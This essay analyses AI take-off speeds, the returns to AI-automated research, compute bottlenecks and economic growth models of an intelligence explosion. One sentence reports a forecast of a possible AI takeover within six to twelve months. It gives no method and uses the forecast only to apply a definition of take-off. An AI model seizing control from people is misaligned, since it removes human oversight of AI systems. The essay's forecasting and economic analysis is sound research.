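Many people use "slow take-off" to mean that progress is smooth, with no sudden jumps. The LessWrong post *"Slow" takeoff is a terrible term for "maybe even faster takeoff, actually"* says this usage has wasted a lot of time. If AI systems help to build their successors throughout, progress is smooth but may well reach superintelligence sooner than if they contributed nothing until the end. Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds* compares smooth progress to the face of Mount Everest, which is very steep even though each point is only slightly higher or lower than the points a millimeter away.

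Even smooth progress can fail Christiano's test. A reply to *A "slow takeoff" might still look fast* describes a scenario in which AI can do any human job, so world output is the sum of what people and AI produce. Here, people's output stays at 1 while AI's output multiplies by the same factor every year.

| Yearly growth of AI's output | World output when the first one-year doubling starts | Growth of world output in the previous four years | Result |
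|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5-fold | 3 | 2.85-fold | Slow |
| 3-fold | 2 | 1.98-fold | Fast, only just |
| 4-fold | 1.5 | 1.5-fold | Fast |

AI's output grows steadily in every row, but it is too small a share of world output to matter until late. By then it may be growing fast enough to double world output within a year. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) estimated that leading AI companies' revenue was growing about fourfold a year. Revenue is a poor measure of what AI produces, and earlier fast-growing technology industries all slowed down eventually. But if AI's output did grow at that pace for long enough, take-off would be fast under Christiano's test even without a sudden breakthrough.

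One of Yudkowsky's main points against Christiano was that smooth change in one quantity doesn't guarantee smooth change in another. In a nuclear reactor, the multiplication factor can rise gradually from 0.999 to 1.001. Over 10,000 rounds of fission, a factor of 0.999 divides the number of neutrons by about 22,000, while a factor of 1.001 multiplies it by about 22,000. Christiano accepted that a continuous process can end very quickly, but he objected to the idea that AI would contribute almost nothing to AI research until it could suddenly double its own capability in seconds. He expected AI to overtake human researchers while working at roughly their speed, with its capability doubling in about a year at first and then faster. He thought a hard take-off was very likely, however, if people refused to use AI for AI research for reasons unrelated to its abilities and then one day changed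 their minds.

Forecasters use the term "timelines" for a separate question, which is when take-off will begin. One commenter on the LessWrong post imagines that superintelligence takes 10^34 calculations to train, and that the first AI able to transform the economy takes about a third as many. Companies might not be able to afford either for decades, and then build both within a year of each other. In that case, timelines would be long and take-off short, even though progress had been smooth throughout.

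Christiano wrote that slow take-off means AI has a larger impact on the world, sooner. Yudkowsky replied that people who expect a slow take-off usually expect the large impact later, counting from today. Both can be right, because Christiano's claim holds the arrival date of superintelligence fixed and Yudkowsky's does not. If superintelligence arrives in 2040 either way, a slow take-off brings large effects before 2040 that a fast one would not. But someone who expects a slow take-off may also expect superintelligence in 2060, with the first large effects in 2050.

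Christiano's expectations have since become much more urgent. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Christiano predicts very rapid progress very soon, with a possible AI takeover within six to twelve months. World output is not close to completing a four-year doubling. If such a takeover led directly to a year in which output doubled, take-off would be fast by Christiano's test, which counts it as slow only if a four-year doubling is completed first.

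### Measures in use in 2025 and 2026

Several commenters on the LessWrong post wanted to replace labels like "slow" and "fast" with a starting point, an end point and a length of time. They noted that "slow" means more than ten years to one person and more than six months to another. The AI Futures Project now does roughly what they asked for, with a model that measures take-off by the time between named milestones.

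| Milestone | What the AI system can do |
|---|---|
| Automated Coder | Replace an AI company's entire coding staff |
| Superhuman AI Researcher | Replace all the company's human researchers |
| Superintelligent AI Researcher | Surpass the company's best researcher by twice as much as that researcher surpasses the median one |
| Top-human-Expert-Dominating AI | Match or beat the top experts at virtually all mental tasks |
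| Artificial Superintelligence | Surpass the best people by twice as much as they surpass the median professional, at virtually all mental tasks |

In December 2025 Eli Lifland, one of the group's forecasters, estimated a 30% chance of getting from the first milestone to the last within a year and a 60% chance within three years. The model's figures were 26% and 43%. He raised them mainly because the model leaves out the automation of chip-making and of the wider economy. The last milestone is much easier to reach than superintelligence as Chalmers defined it, so a forecast for one doesn't apply to the other.

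Measures of take-off differ just as much in where they start. Davidson's main measure runs from AI that could readily automate 20% of mental tasks, weighted by what people earn from them, to AI that could automate all of them. In 2023 he expected this to take about three years. His measure stops at about the point where Bostrom's begins. He thought people disagreed more about this earlier period than about the one from human level to superintelligence, according to his summary for Open Philanthropy. METR, which evaluates AI systems, starts take-off at the Superhuman AI Researcher in *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), and treats everything before that milestone as timelines.

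Davidson also proposed measuring take-off by output, as the time it takes for growth to rise from 5% to 20% a year. In the future where capability rises rapidly but its use is delayed, growth goes from 4% to 20% between one year and the next, so take-off is almost instantaneous by this measure but slow by Christiano's test. Because the two output measures can disagree, measuring output instead of capability doesn't settle which future has the faster take-off.

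In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) compared real progress with AI 2027, a scenario their group published in April 2025. They found that AI was advancing at about 65% of the scenario's pace, and raised the estimate to about 75% in July 2026. In the scenario, AI goes from fully automated coding to superintelligence during 2027. At 65% of the scenario's pace, this would run from late 2027 to mid-2029.

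By the autumn the estimates were considerably higher. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reports METR's estimate that Anthropic is making about as much progress in one month as it historically made in two, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 months. METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration. The forecasters all concluded that a Superhuman AI Researcher would probably arrive in 2027 unless companies or governments deliberately slowed down.

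A pace of two months of progress per calendar month doesn't determine how long take-off will last. If superintelligence is 36 months of ordinary progress away and the pace stays at two, reaching it takes 18 months. If the pace doubles after every 12 months' worth of progress, reaching it takes ten and a half. METR's figure is an estimate of the present pace, and the forecast for 2027 also depends on how that pace will change.

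Planned Obsolescence's *Not all short timelines are created equal*, by the AI forecaster Ajeya Cotra, proposes a measure between capability and output. It asks how many years of progress, at the old human pace, fields such as batteries, materials and robotics would make in each calendar year if AI automated all the mental work of scientists and engineers in 2028. People who expect a fast take-off think that physical technology would hardly change for some months, while AI improved itself, and would then advance by centuries within months, weeks or even days. In the slow version, AI has to automate chip-making and other physical work before the feedback starts, so the same transformation takes a few years and people see it coming. Cotra suspects that most people who aren't worried about extinction expect research to speed up only modestly or to continue at its present pace. They may agree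 that human-level AI is a year or two away and still expect no take-off.

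## Whether AI research done by AI would accelerate

A take-off may not happen, because research may get harder faster than AI can add researchers. That is a question about capability, separate from any question about GDP. Recent work uses an equation from economics to reduce it to a comparison of two numbers.

### Deriving the test

Charles Jones published the equation in 1995, in a theory of growth in which new ideas become harder to find. Ord writes it as

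rate of change of A = δ × L^λ × A^(1 − β)

where A is the level of technology, L is the number of researchers and δ is how productive each one is. The exponent λ allows for duplicated effort. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. If λ is 0.5, they make progress only 1.4 times as fast, because some of them repeat each other's work. The exponent β describes how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is 0.5, then after technology has doubled, the same researchers improve it by a percentage that is 29% smaller each year.

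With a fixed number of human researchers, the growth exponent is 1 − β. This is below 1 whenever ideas get harder to find, so progress slows unless the number of researchers keeps rising.

Now suppose AI systems do all the research, and let A be the efficiency of their software, meaning how much research a given amount of computing power can do. The number of researchers is then C × A, where C is the computing power that runs them. Putting C × A in place of L gives

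rate of change of A = δ × C^λ × A^(1 + λ − β)

If C stays fixed, this is the equation from the first section with p = 1 + λ − β. Improving the software now adds researchers, which raises the exponent by λ, but it also uses up the easier ideas, which lowers the exponent by β. Progress accelerates only if λ is greater than β, which is the same as the returns to research, r = λ/β, being greater than 1.

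| λ | β | r = λ/β | p = 1 + λ − β | Each doubling of efficiency takes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.75 | 0.8 | 0.85 | 11% longer than the last |
| 0.6 | 0.6 | 1 | 1 | as long as the last |
| 0.6 | 0.5 | 1.2 | 1.1 | 7% less time than the last |
| 0.6 | 0.3 | 2 | 1.3 | 19% less time than the last |

The meaning of r varies between papers. Ord uses it for the growth exponent, which is p here, while Chan and colleagues use it for λ/β. Both quantities pass 1 at the same point, but for the last row of the table Ord would report 1.3 and Chan and colleagues would report 2. Some authors also count everything spent on research as an input, while others count only the researchers' labor, which gives a lower r.

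Researchers can estimate r without knowing λ and β separately. If technology has improved at a steady percentage rate, the benefit of extra research input must have just offset the growing difficulty of the work, and r equals the growth rate of technology divided by the growth rate of research input.

### What falling research productivity implies

The best-known evidence that ideas get harder to find comes from Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones and two colleagues in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020). They found that doubling the density of computer chips took more than 18 times as many researchers by 2014 as in the early 1970s. They also found falling research productivity in agriculture and medicine.

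Falling productivity shows only that β is above zero, although people sometimes cite this work as evidence against an intelligence explosion. Chip density doubled roughly every two years, or about 21 times over the period, while the number of researchers grew 18-fold, which is a little over four doublings. Dividing the first number of doublings by the second gives an r of about 5, which easily passes the test even though chip research became much harder.

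The US economy as a whole fails this test. The estimate for it that Trammell and Korinek cite corresponds to a β of about 3 and an r of about one third. The figures for chips and for the whole economy differ so widely that neither is a good guide to AI software.

### Estimates for software

*Estimating Idea Production*, a 2024 survey of methods by Ege Erdil, Tamay Besiroglu and Anson Ho, covers several kinds of software. Davidson and colleagues report the resulting values of r as about 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for linear programming, 1.4 for image recognition and 3.5 for programs that solve logical problems. In a 2025 report for Forethought, Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson divided the rate of software improvement by the growth of research input and got a range of 1 to 4, which they lowered to between 0.5 and 2 to allow for limited computing power for experiments.

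Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, made new estimates for three fields, using the number of published papers as a proxy for research effort. The central estimates were 1.26 for computer vision, 1.89 for language models, and above 1 for reinforcement learning. Only the interval for language models, 1.07 to 3.21, lay entirely above 1. The interval for reinforcement learning was 0.38 to 2.71.

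If those central estimates are right, the acceleration would be rapid. Chan and colleagues average them, which gives a λ of 1.40 and a β of 1.01, and assume that the first doubling of efficiency takes 4.5 months. Each doubling then takes 76% as long as the last, and progress becomes ten times faster within about a year and a half. But a λ of 1.40 means that twice as many researchers make progress 2.6 times as fast, whereas duplicated effort would make it less than twice as fast. Counting papers may miss much of the research that went into these fields. If λ were 1 and r stayed the same, the tenfold speed-up would take about 23 months, so the value of λ matters less than whether r is above 1.

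These estimates of r could be biased in either direction. Ho and Whitfill point out that language models use "residual connections", an idea inspired by work in computer vision, so a count of language papers leaves out some of the effort behind them. Academic research has probably grown more slowly than research at AI companies, so a broader measure of effort would show slower growth in inputs for the same progress, and therefore a higher r.

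Growth in computing power biases the estimates in the other direction. Companies used more computing power every year while these improvements took place, and some of the improvements, such as the transformer architecture behind today's language models, help much more in large training runs than in small ones. Some of the progress counted as the work of researchers in the estimates may therefore have depended on growth in computing power, which the test holds fixed.

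The estimates also measure something slightly different from what the test requires. Most track how much computing power it takes to train a system, but the number of AI researchers a company can have depends on how much it takes to run it. Economists checked Jones's equation against economies in which research grew by a few percent a year, and nobody has tested it on a research workforce that grows a hundredfold in a year or two.

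Davidson and colleagues used evidence of this kind to estimate the odds, mentioned earlier, that each feedback loop could sustain acceleration on its own. For software, they put r at around 1 or slightly higher, so they give it only about a 50% chance. For chip technology, they start from an r of 5 for all inputs and reduce it to 3, because human thinking is only about 60% of what goes into chip research. They double this to 6, since better chips also allow companies to train more capable systems, then lower it to 4 because returns diminish over time. They still give chip technology only about a 65% chance, partly in deference to experts who think today's chip technology is approaching fundamental limits. For chip production, they consider r robustly above 1 and give it an 80% chance.

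When loops work together, their values of r add up. Davidson and colleagues put the odds of acceleration at about 75% for software and chip technology combined, and 90% for all three loops. They call their work a rough research note, and the odds are judgments, not calculations. The loops could also fail for the same reason, because r will be lower for all of them if extra intelligence turns out to help little with research.

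### The compute objection

The derivation assumed that AI research needs only researchers. In practice, researchers also need computing power to test their ideas, and an explosion driven by software alone would not increase the supply. If a company had a million AI researchers but no more computing power for experiments than before, most of them might have to wait to test their ideas.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, add experiments to the equation, so research effort depends on both labor and computing power. In the notation used here, σ is the elasticity of substitution between the two, and γ is the weight of computing power in research. Their conditions for an explosion are as follows.

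| σ between labor and computing power | Condition for an explosion | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Above 1 | λ > β | r above 1, as before |
| Exactly 1 | (1 − γ) × λ > β | r above 1/(1 − γ) |
| Below 1 | β < 0 | Ideas that get easier to find |

When σ is above 1, a growing number of AI researchers can eventually make up for the lack of extra experiments, perhaps by designing each one more carefully, so the original test applies. When σ is exactly 1, more researchers always help, but by less. When σ is below 1, research effort has a ceiling no matter how many researchers there are, so growth can keep accelerating only if each discovery makes the next one easier. But if that were true, a fixed number of human researchers could cause an explosion without AI. Whitfill and Wu find this fairly implausible, and the record of falling research productivity supports them.

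To estimate σ, they collected data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. If computing power becomes cheaper relative to researchers, a company that can easily swap one for the other will buy much more computing power per researcher. The companies did this, and the estimate of σ was 2.58, well above 1.

They then tried a second version, in which researchers need experiments close to the size of the largest training runs. Each unit of computing power became cheaper over the decade, but the largest runs grew so quickly that the price of one such experiment rose faster than wages. Companies nevertheless spent a growing share of their money on computing power, which suggests that they could not do without the experiments. The estimate of σ in this version was −0.10. A negative σ is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero.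 A σ of zero would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

So the same 27 observations imply either that a software explosion is possible or that it almost certainly isn't, depending on what counts as an experiment. The data can't show which definition is right, because Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research computing. They assumed that it was always one third of training computing, based on a news report about OpenAI in 2024. This in effect holds constant the number of large experiments, which is one of the inputs whose effect they want to measure. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, cite a very different estimate for the same company and year, in which 90% of research and development computing went to experiments and 10% to final training runs. A constant ratio would give the same result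 whatever its level, but with so much doubt about a single year, there is little reason to believe that the ratio was constant.

Ho and Whitfill estimate that computing power makes up about two-thirds of research spending at AI companies. In the middle case, where σ is exactly 1, this means r must exceed 3 rather than 1. Dividing their estimates of r by three gives 0.42 for computer vision and 0.63 for language models, and their other central estimates also fall below 1 when divided by three. Software could still improve quickly, since the world's stock of AI chips has been growing about 3.3-fold a year, but its progress would slow without that growth.

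### Replies to the objection

A σ below 1 limits acceleration, but the limit may be high, as Tom Davidson argues in *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* With his σ of about 0.83, an unlimited supply of superintelligent researchers would speed up software progress about 30 times, fitting a year of progress into 12 days. With a σ of 0.5, as in the first section's example, the limit would be only twofold. The conditions in the table are for acceleration that never stops, but a temporary speed-up of 30 times would satisfy most definitions of an intelligence explosion. Davidson's argument is strong if σ is a little below 1 but fails if σ is close to zero.

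Some historical evidence also counts against a very low σ. Computing power per researcher has changed by several orders of magnitude, and neither input has yet become a hard limit. However, the number of near-frontier experiments per researcher has changed far less, so this is weak evidence about the second version of the model.

AI researchers might also learn more from small experiments. Chan and colleagues note that researchers can already extrapolate from very small training runs to much larger ones. If experiments a thousandth of the size were reliably informative, the same computing power could run a thousand times as many. But Whitfill and Wu show that a fixed advantage of this kind leaves the conditions for an explosion unchanged. To change them, AI researchers would have to keep getting better at extrapolation. More efficient software doesn't solve the problem by itself, because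 it also makes the largest training runs more powerful, which raises the standard that experiments have to match.

Better algorithms may also be of little use without larger training runs. Hans Gundlach and colleagues retrained older designs with and without particular innovations, and accounted for a 6,930-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023. All but about 2.6-fold of it depended on scale. Cunningham and colleagues accept that this is a serious problem for the usual estimates, but suggest that companies found algorithms suited to large runs because they were planning large runs, and that researchers with a fixed amount of computing power would look for different improvements. This is plausible, since academic researchers already do so to some extent, but nobody knows how many such improvements there are.

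The supply of computing power can also grow. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models several fields of research that help one another, in an economy that pays for more research as it grows. In a simple simulation, fully automating software research and automating 5% of work in other sectors leads to a singularity within six years. This answers the objection, but the explosion is no longer in software alone, and the outcome depends partly on the wider economy.

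### Estimates from 2026

Two papers from the autumn of 2026 use data on recent AI systems. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, separates two kinds of progress that earlier estimates had combined. AI systems can become cheaper to run on research tasks they already do, which in effect adds researchers, or they can learn to do tasks that previously needed people. In his model, research accelerates only if both happen fast enough. If AI only gets cheaper, the tasks that still need people limit the pace of research, and if it only learns new tasks, a fixed amount of computing power has to cover more work.

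The first condition is close to the original test. Tadepalli estimates that efficiency has been growing at a continuous rate of 0.92 a year and research staff at 0.86, which gives an r of 1.07, with a 95% interval from 0.45 to 2.52. For the second condition, he uses METR's measurements of the longest tasks that AI systems can complete. That length has doubled about every 131 days since 2023, and each doubling removes about 60% of the research work that still needs people. The result is 3.45, with an interval from 0.60 to 8.22, and again anything above 1 is enough.

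Both conditions held in 49% of 200,000 simulations that varied the uncertain inputs. Tadepalli warns against reading this as the probability of an explosion. His model leaves out computing power for experiments, so it doesn't resolve the compute objection. If σ were 1 and experiments took the two-thirds share that Ho and Whitfill estimate, the efficiency figure would fall from 1.07 to about 0.36.

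Cunningham and colleagues ask instead whether the loop already sustains itself while people still do part of the research. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests. By their rough calculation, progress would accelerate without any growth in staff or computing power if each additional point made AI research at least 15% more productive. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was released in February 2025, when AI had no clear effect on engineers' productivity. Anthropic's engineers more recently reported that Claude made them about four times as productive, which works out to 9% per point. Reaching the 15% threshold would have required a more than ninefold gain over those 16 points.

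The fourfold figure is probably too high, because it comes from the engineers' own impressions and coding is only part of research. So the loop was probably further from sustaining itself than 9% suggests. But Cunningham and colleagues think the gain per point is rising, so an average since early 2025 may understate the effect of the newest systems. Their result is compatible with an r above 1, because r describes what would happen once AI did all the research.

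They also cite a direct test of whether AI research runs into diminishing returns. METR had AI agents try to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model. The agents found the first improvements cheaply but gained almost nothing more after spending a few thousand dollars, whereas people kept finding improvements at roughly $2,500 for each 1% gain in speed. This suggests that today's agents exhaust the easy ideas quickly, but the test covers only one task, and the agents' results come from a single run.

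A software explosion is possible on this evidence, but the case for it is weaker than the central estimates of r suggest. Most of those estimates are only a little above 1, and a modest correction for experiments would bring them below 1.

### The measurement that would settle it

Tadepalli calculates that knowing how fast AI systems are becoming cheaper to run would remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether an explosion occurs in his model, more than all the other inputs together. But knowing this rate would not show whether extra AI researchers are useful when computing power for experiments is fixed.

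An AI company could test that directly. Cunningham and colleagues suggest giving research teams randomly chosen amounts of labor and computing power, and using AI labor to make the experiment cheaper. The company would double the AI labor of some teams, leave their computing power for experiments unchanged, and measure how much faster they improve the software. It would also need to track how much harder improvements become as the software gets better.

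Suppose doubling AI labor makes progress 30% faster, while each doubling of software efficiency makes further progress 20% slower for the same effort. Since doubling efficiency also doubles AI labor, each doubling multiplies the pace of progress by 1.3 × 0.8 = 1.04, and progress accelerates. If doubling AI labor makes progress only 20% faster, the factor is 0.96 and progress slows.

Testing one doubling of AI labor would not be enough, because if σ is below 1, the first doubling may help a great deal and the tenth hardly at all. The company would have to repeat the test with 10 or 100 times as much AI labor, and check that the improvements still worked in its largest training runs. Ho and Whitfill point out that this check takes enough computing power for a frontier training run, which only a few companies have. Cunningham and colleagues also propose a much cheaper substitute, which is to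 ask research managers how much faster their teams would progress with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or both.

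## Whether a runaway in capability would become a runaway in output

If an AI company ran that test and found that its AI researchers could keep speeding up, its systems might soon outperform people at all purely mental work. Economists and computer scientists disagree most about what would happen next, because much of the economy consists of other work, such as building, nursing, transport and laboratory experiments.

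### An intelligence explosion inside a growth model

Aghion and colleagues put this case into a growth model, as the fourth of their examples. They divide work into cognitive and physical tasks. Let C be productivity at cognitive tasks and P productivity at physical ones. An AI system works on improving itself, so

rate of change of C = C^(1 + ω)

If ω is above 0, the growth exponent is above 1 and C becomes infinite at a finite date. This can affect output in two ways.

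A runaway in capability could raise output directly, through production. If firms could replace physical work with more thinking (a σ of 1 or more), infinite C would mean infinite output. But a restaurant with infinitely good menus, accounts and staff schedules still has to cook the food. Aghion and colleagues think hardly anyone would dispute that physical tasks are essential, which puts σ below 1, and they conclude that the effect on output by this route might be modest.

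The indirect route is through research. Superintelligent machines could invent better ways of doing physical work:

rate of change of P = C^η × F(K, L)

Here F is what ordinary machines and labor contribute to research, and η is how strongly intelligence speeds up physical invention. Aghion and colleagues conclude that P explodes along with C whenever η is above 0, and that output follows, but the size of η matters a great deal. The table sets ω at 1, holds F at 1, and starts C and P at 1.

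| Time | C | P if η = 0.5 | P if η = 1 | P if η = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | 2.4 | 3.3 | 10 |
| 0.999 | 1,000 | 2.9 | 7.9 | 1,000 |
| 1 | infinite | 3 | infinite | infinite |

With η at 0.5, physical productivity (P) has only tripled by the time intelligence (C) becomes infinite. P would become infinite immediately afterwards, but only because C already was. If C stopped at a million instead, P would rise by 1,000 in each later unit of time. That would transform the world, but the percentage growth rate of P would fall after the initial jump unless the extra output funded more research. So an intelligence explosion could cause enormous progress in physical technology without causing a growth explosion. The example doesn't establish the actual value of η, which probably differs between fields.

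### Limits that intelligence might not remove

Aghion and colleagues raised several objections to their own examples. The simplest is that machines may never do every essential task. If σ is below 1, that would rule out a runaway in output.

Even if machines did every task, ideas might keep getting harder to find. This is partly because scientists have to learn more and more before they can contribute anything new. An AI system that could absorb far more of what is known might escape that problem, but it would still run out of easy discoveries. Aghion and colleagues compare this to fishing, where AI might solve a problem with the fishermen but "would not change what is in the pond".

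The objection most specific to output is that natural laws limit some essential tasks. The fastest computers went from about 500,000 operations a second in 1943 to 90 million billion in 2016, while power plants became only modestly more efficient. Carnot's theorem caps the share of heat that an engine can turn into work, at 66% for a plant that takes in heat at 600°C and releases it at 25°C. If that plant already converts 40%, even a superintelligent engineer could raise its efficiency by at most a factor of 1.65 at those temperatures. When σ is below 1, slow-improving tasks such as power generation eventually determine growth.

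Natural laws such as Carnot's theorem are a good argument against infinite output, but a weaker one against very fast growth. Carnot's theorem limits the efficiency of each power plant, but an economy can still build more plants. Aghion and colleagues acknowledge that growth could still accelerate if machines could do all the remaining tasks cheaply and those tasks improved somewhat. Natural laws would matter most if they also limited the supply of something that more machines could not provide, such as land or energy.

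### Infinitely good software

Charles Jones, an economist who worked on the fourth example, illustrated the direct route in a May 2026 talk. He said that infinite software would make the United States "just 2% richer", because software is about 2% of GDP.

The formula behind this comes from Jones and Tonetti's weak-link model. If machines become infinitely productive at tasks that now account for a share s of GDP, and nothing else changes, then

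output after / output before = (1/(1 − s))^(σ/(1 − σ))

A task's share of GDP measures how scarce it is. Software that is already cheap and plentiful limits output very little, so removing its remaining scarcity adds little. The table also covers a more ambitious case, in which machines become infinitely good at half the work people now do. Jones and Tonetti use that half, which accounts for about a third of GDP, to represent all cognitive labor.

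| σ across tasks | Output with infinite software | Output with infinite cognitive labor |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.009 times today's | 1.19 times today's |
| 0.5 | 1.02 | 1.5 |
| 0.75 | 1.06 | 3.4 |
| 0.9 | 1.20 | 38 |
| 1 | infinite | infinite |

The 2% figure assumes a σ of 0.5. Jones and Tonetti prefer 0.3, which gives less than 1%. For software, the result stays small over a wide range of σ values, but for cognitive labor it depends heavily on σ.

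The example is narrower than it seems, because software's share of GDP reflects what software does now. A program that could do an accountant's or an engineer's job would count as cognitive labor instead. The formula also assumes that workers don't move between cognitive and physical work. If AI took over all cognitive work, the displaced workers could take up physical work. With σ at 0.3, output would rise by 48% instead of 19% if they were as good at it as the people already doing it. Many would not be, so the increase would probably fall between those figures. Neither figure amounts to a runaway, but both leave out any effect on research.

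### Bottlenecks in research

Research also has weak links. In *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, Benjamin Jones (2025) models a laboratory that divides a fixed budget between people and machines, which include microscopes and particle accelerators as well as AI. He shows that AI's effect on a field depends on the share of research tasks AI can do, how well it does them, and how easily one task can make up for another.

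In his model, making the machines 1% better speeds up progress by s%, where s is the machines' current share of research spending. If a laboratory spends 20% of its budget on machines, making them 10% better speeds up its work by about 2%. As the machines improve further, the laboratory needs to spend less on what they do and more on the tasks that still need people. The machines' share of spending therefore falls, and each further gain in intelligence speeds up progress by less.

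The model also implies a limit on how much infinitely capable machines could speed up a laboratory that had previously relied entirely on people.

| Share of research tasks that machines do | Greatest speed-up if σ is 0 | If σ is 0.3 | If σ is 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 times | 2.7 times | 4 times |
| 90% | 10 times | 27 times | 100 times |
| 99% | 100 times | 720 times | 10,000 times |

When σ is 0, this is Amdahl's law. A higher σ raises the limit because extra machine work can partly replace human work, as when a good simulation makes some experiments unnecessary.

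Research could therefore speed up a great deal despite bottlenecks. A field where machines did 90% of the tasks might make a decade of progress in a few months. But that would be a one-off gain unless machines kept taking over the remaining tasks. The figures may also be too high for the whole economy, because one laboratory can hire more people at the going wage, but a country that tried to do so in every field would run short of scientists.

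Benjamin Jones intends people to apply the model one field at a time. Someone developing a cancer drug has to test it in cells, animals and people, and much of that work is still beyond AI. Software research needs much less physical work, which is one reason to expect AI capability to accelerate before medicine or manufacturing. He also warns of "double bottlenecks", where new ideas have to get past the weak links in research and then those in the production of goods.

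### What weak links did to past growth

Jones and Tonetti combine production and research in one model, and base it on the history of the US economy. They start with past automation, using an equation for the growth of total factor productivity:

productivity growth = baseline + capital's share of income × (improvement of machines − improvement of people)

The baseline covers people getting better at their tasks and anything else that raises productivity in general. For private business between 1950 and 2023, the baseline was at most −0.1% a year, capital's average share of income was 35%, and machines improved at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people. Combined, these figures give the 1.2% annual productivity growth shown in official statistics. Nearly all of that growth came from machines, and very little from people getting better at particular tasks.

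They then imagine that automation had stopped in 1950, so that machines kept improving at the tasks they already did but never took on new ones. Those tasks become so cheap that capital's share of income falls almost to zero by 2023, rather than the actual 42%, and further improvement in the machines stops mattering. Halting automation would have removed 87% of the productivity growth since 1950. If machines must take on new tasks to keep raising output, even spectacular progress at the tasks AI already does may have little effect on growth.

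The 87% figure is not very secure. It falls to 57% if σ is 0.1 and rises to 134% if σ is 0.5, meaning that productivity would have fallen. It also depends on how fast machines took over new tasks, which official statistics don't record. Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT to list the essential tasks in each industry and estimate how far machines had taken them over in each decade, a measurement they themselves call "heroic". By these estimates, machines did a third of the tasks in private business in 1950 and 81% in 2023, taking over about 1.7% of the remaining human tasks each year. If the true rate was half that, the minimum gap between the improvement of machines and that of people shrinks from 3.6 points to 0.1, and they give no figure for the lost growth in that case.

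### Two simulated futures

In their March 2026 draft, Jones and Tonetti let automation feed back into research. New ideas make machines better, better machines take over more tasks, and the extra output pays for more research. They simulate one future in which AI continues the historical pattern of automation, and another in which machines throughout the economy improve as fast as they have in the computer industry.

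| | AI continues the historical pattern | The whole economy resembles the computer industry |
|---|---|---|
| Machines improve faster than people by | 3.6 points a year | 9.5 points a year |
| Growth of income per person | 2.5% by 2075 | Over 6% by 2030 and nearly 10% by 2040 |
| Income per person around 2060 | 13% higher than with steady growth | Infinite, unless some tasks always need people |

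The second future has a Type II explosion, but it takes about 40 years from the start of the simulation, and most of the acceleration comes late. In his talk, Jones summed up the results as "Growth could indeed explode — but slowly!"

The dividing line between the two outcomes is similar to the tests for an intelligence explosion. Jones and Tonetti calculate a number that measures how strongly growth feeds on itself, and growth explodes if it is above 1. It is roughly

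(improvement of people + automation rate / (1 − σ)) / growth of output

People improve by 0.5% a year and output grows by 3%. With the historical automation rate of 1.7% and σ at 0.3, the result is just under 1. With the computer industry's rate of about 4%, it is about 2. A lower σ makes the feedback weaker and an explosion less likely.

The exact calculation for the historical pattern gives 0.95, so growth eventually settles at 19% a year instead of exploding. It could easily have given an explosion, since the same number was above 1 in Jones and Tonetti's January draft. That draft also found that freezing automation in 1950 would remove "essentially all" productivity growth, and it put the gain in income by 2060 at 19% instead of 13%. In Jones's talk in May, the gain was 15%, and growth in the computer-industry scenario reached 13% by 2040. Jones and Tonetti labeled both drafts preliminary.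 In every version, the historical pattern produces only a slight acceleration over the next few decades, which makes that result more dependable than any conclusion about whether growth eventually explodes.

They also varied whether some tasks are always left to people. In one version machines eventually do everything, in another 3% of tasks always need people, and in a third the share that needs people keeps shrinking but never reaches zero. If AI continues the historical pattern, growth ultimately explodes in the first version and falls to about 0.5% a year in the second, because people improve no faster than that at the tasks only they can do. The three paths are indistinguishable for the next 75 years. Even after decades of modest effects from AI, it could therefore be impossible to tell from growth figures whether an explosion would follow.

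In an essay on the same ideas, Charles Jones concludes that growth will accelerate only once machines have taken over the vast majority of the weak links. Conversable Economist reads the essay as a forecast that AI's effects on total economic growth will look fairly modest for years, perhaps a couple of decades, however rapidly AI advances.

### Objections to the weak-link forecast

Coey points out that the model pools ideas about AI with all other ideas, so AI systems that design better AI systems can't advance faster than the rest of the economy. The model therefore can't show what an intelligence explosion would do to output.

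He also objects that inventors in the model can't choose which problems to work on. New ideas improve machines by the same percentage at every task, but firms have strong reasons to work on whatever is holding them back. Suppose two tasks are equally important, σ is 0.3, and machines are already a hundred times as productive at one task as at the other. Doubling their productivity at the easy task adds almost nothing to output, while doubling it at the hard one doubles output, so a company with a million AI researchers would put them to work on the hard task.

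This is a serious gap in the model, though its effect may be smaller than it looks. Firms have always had reasons to automate their most expensive bottlenecks, and the historical rate of 1.7% a year already includes whatever they achieved. Aiming AI at these bottlenecks would therefore not change the forecast unless AI were also better than past inventors at solving hard physical problems. Coey argues that it might be, because AI could help scientists find and combine earlier work, which would make ideas easier to find, and could help them choose better experiments. He admits the evidence so far is anecdotal.

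He suggests treating AI systems as digital workers, whose number grows with investment. Jones and Tonetti's model partly allows for this, because machines in it can completely replace people at any task the machines are good enough to do. But the model bases machines' relative ability at different tasks on a pattern fitted to data that end in 2023. If language models have since changed which tasks machines find hard, the model won't reflect that change.

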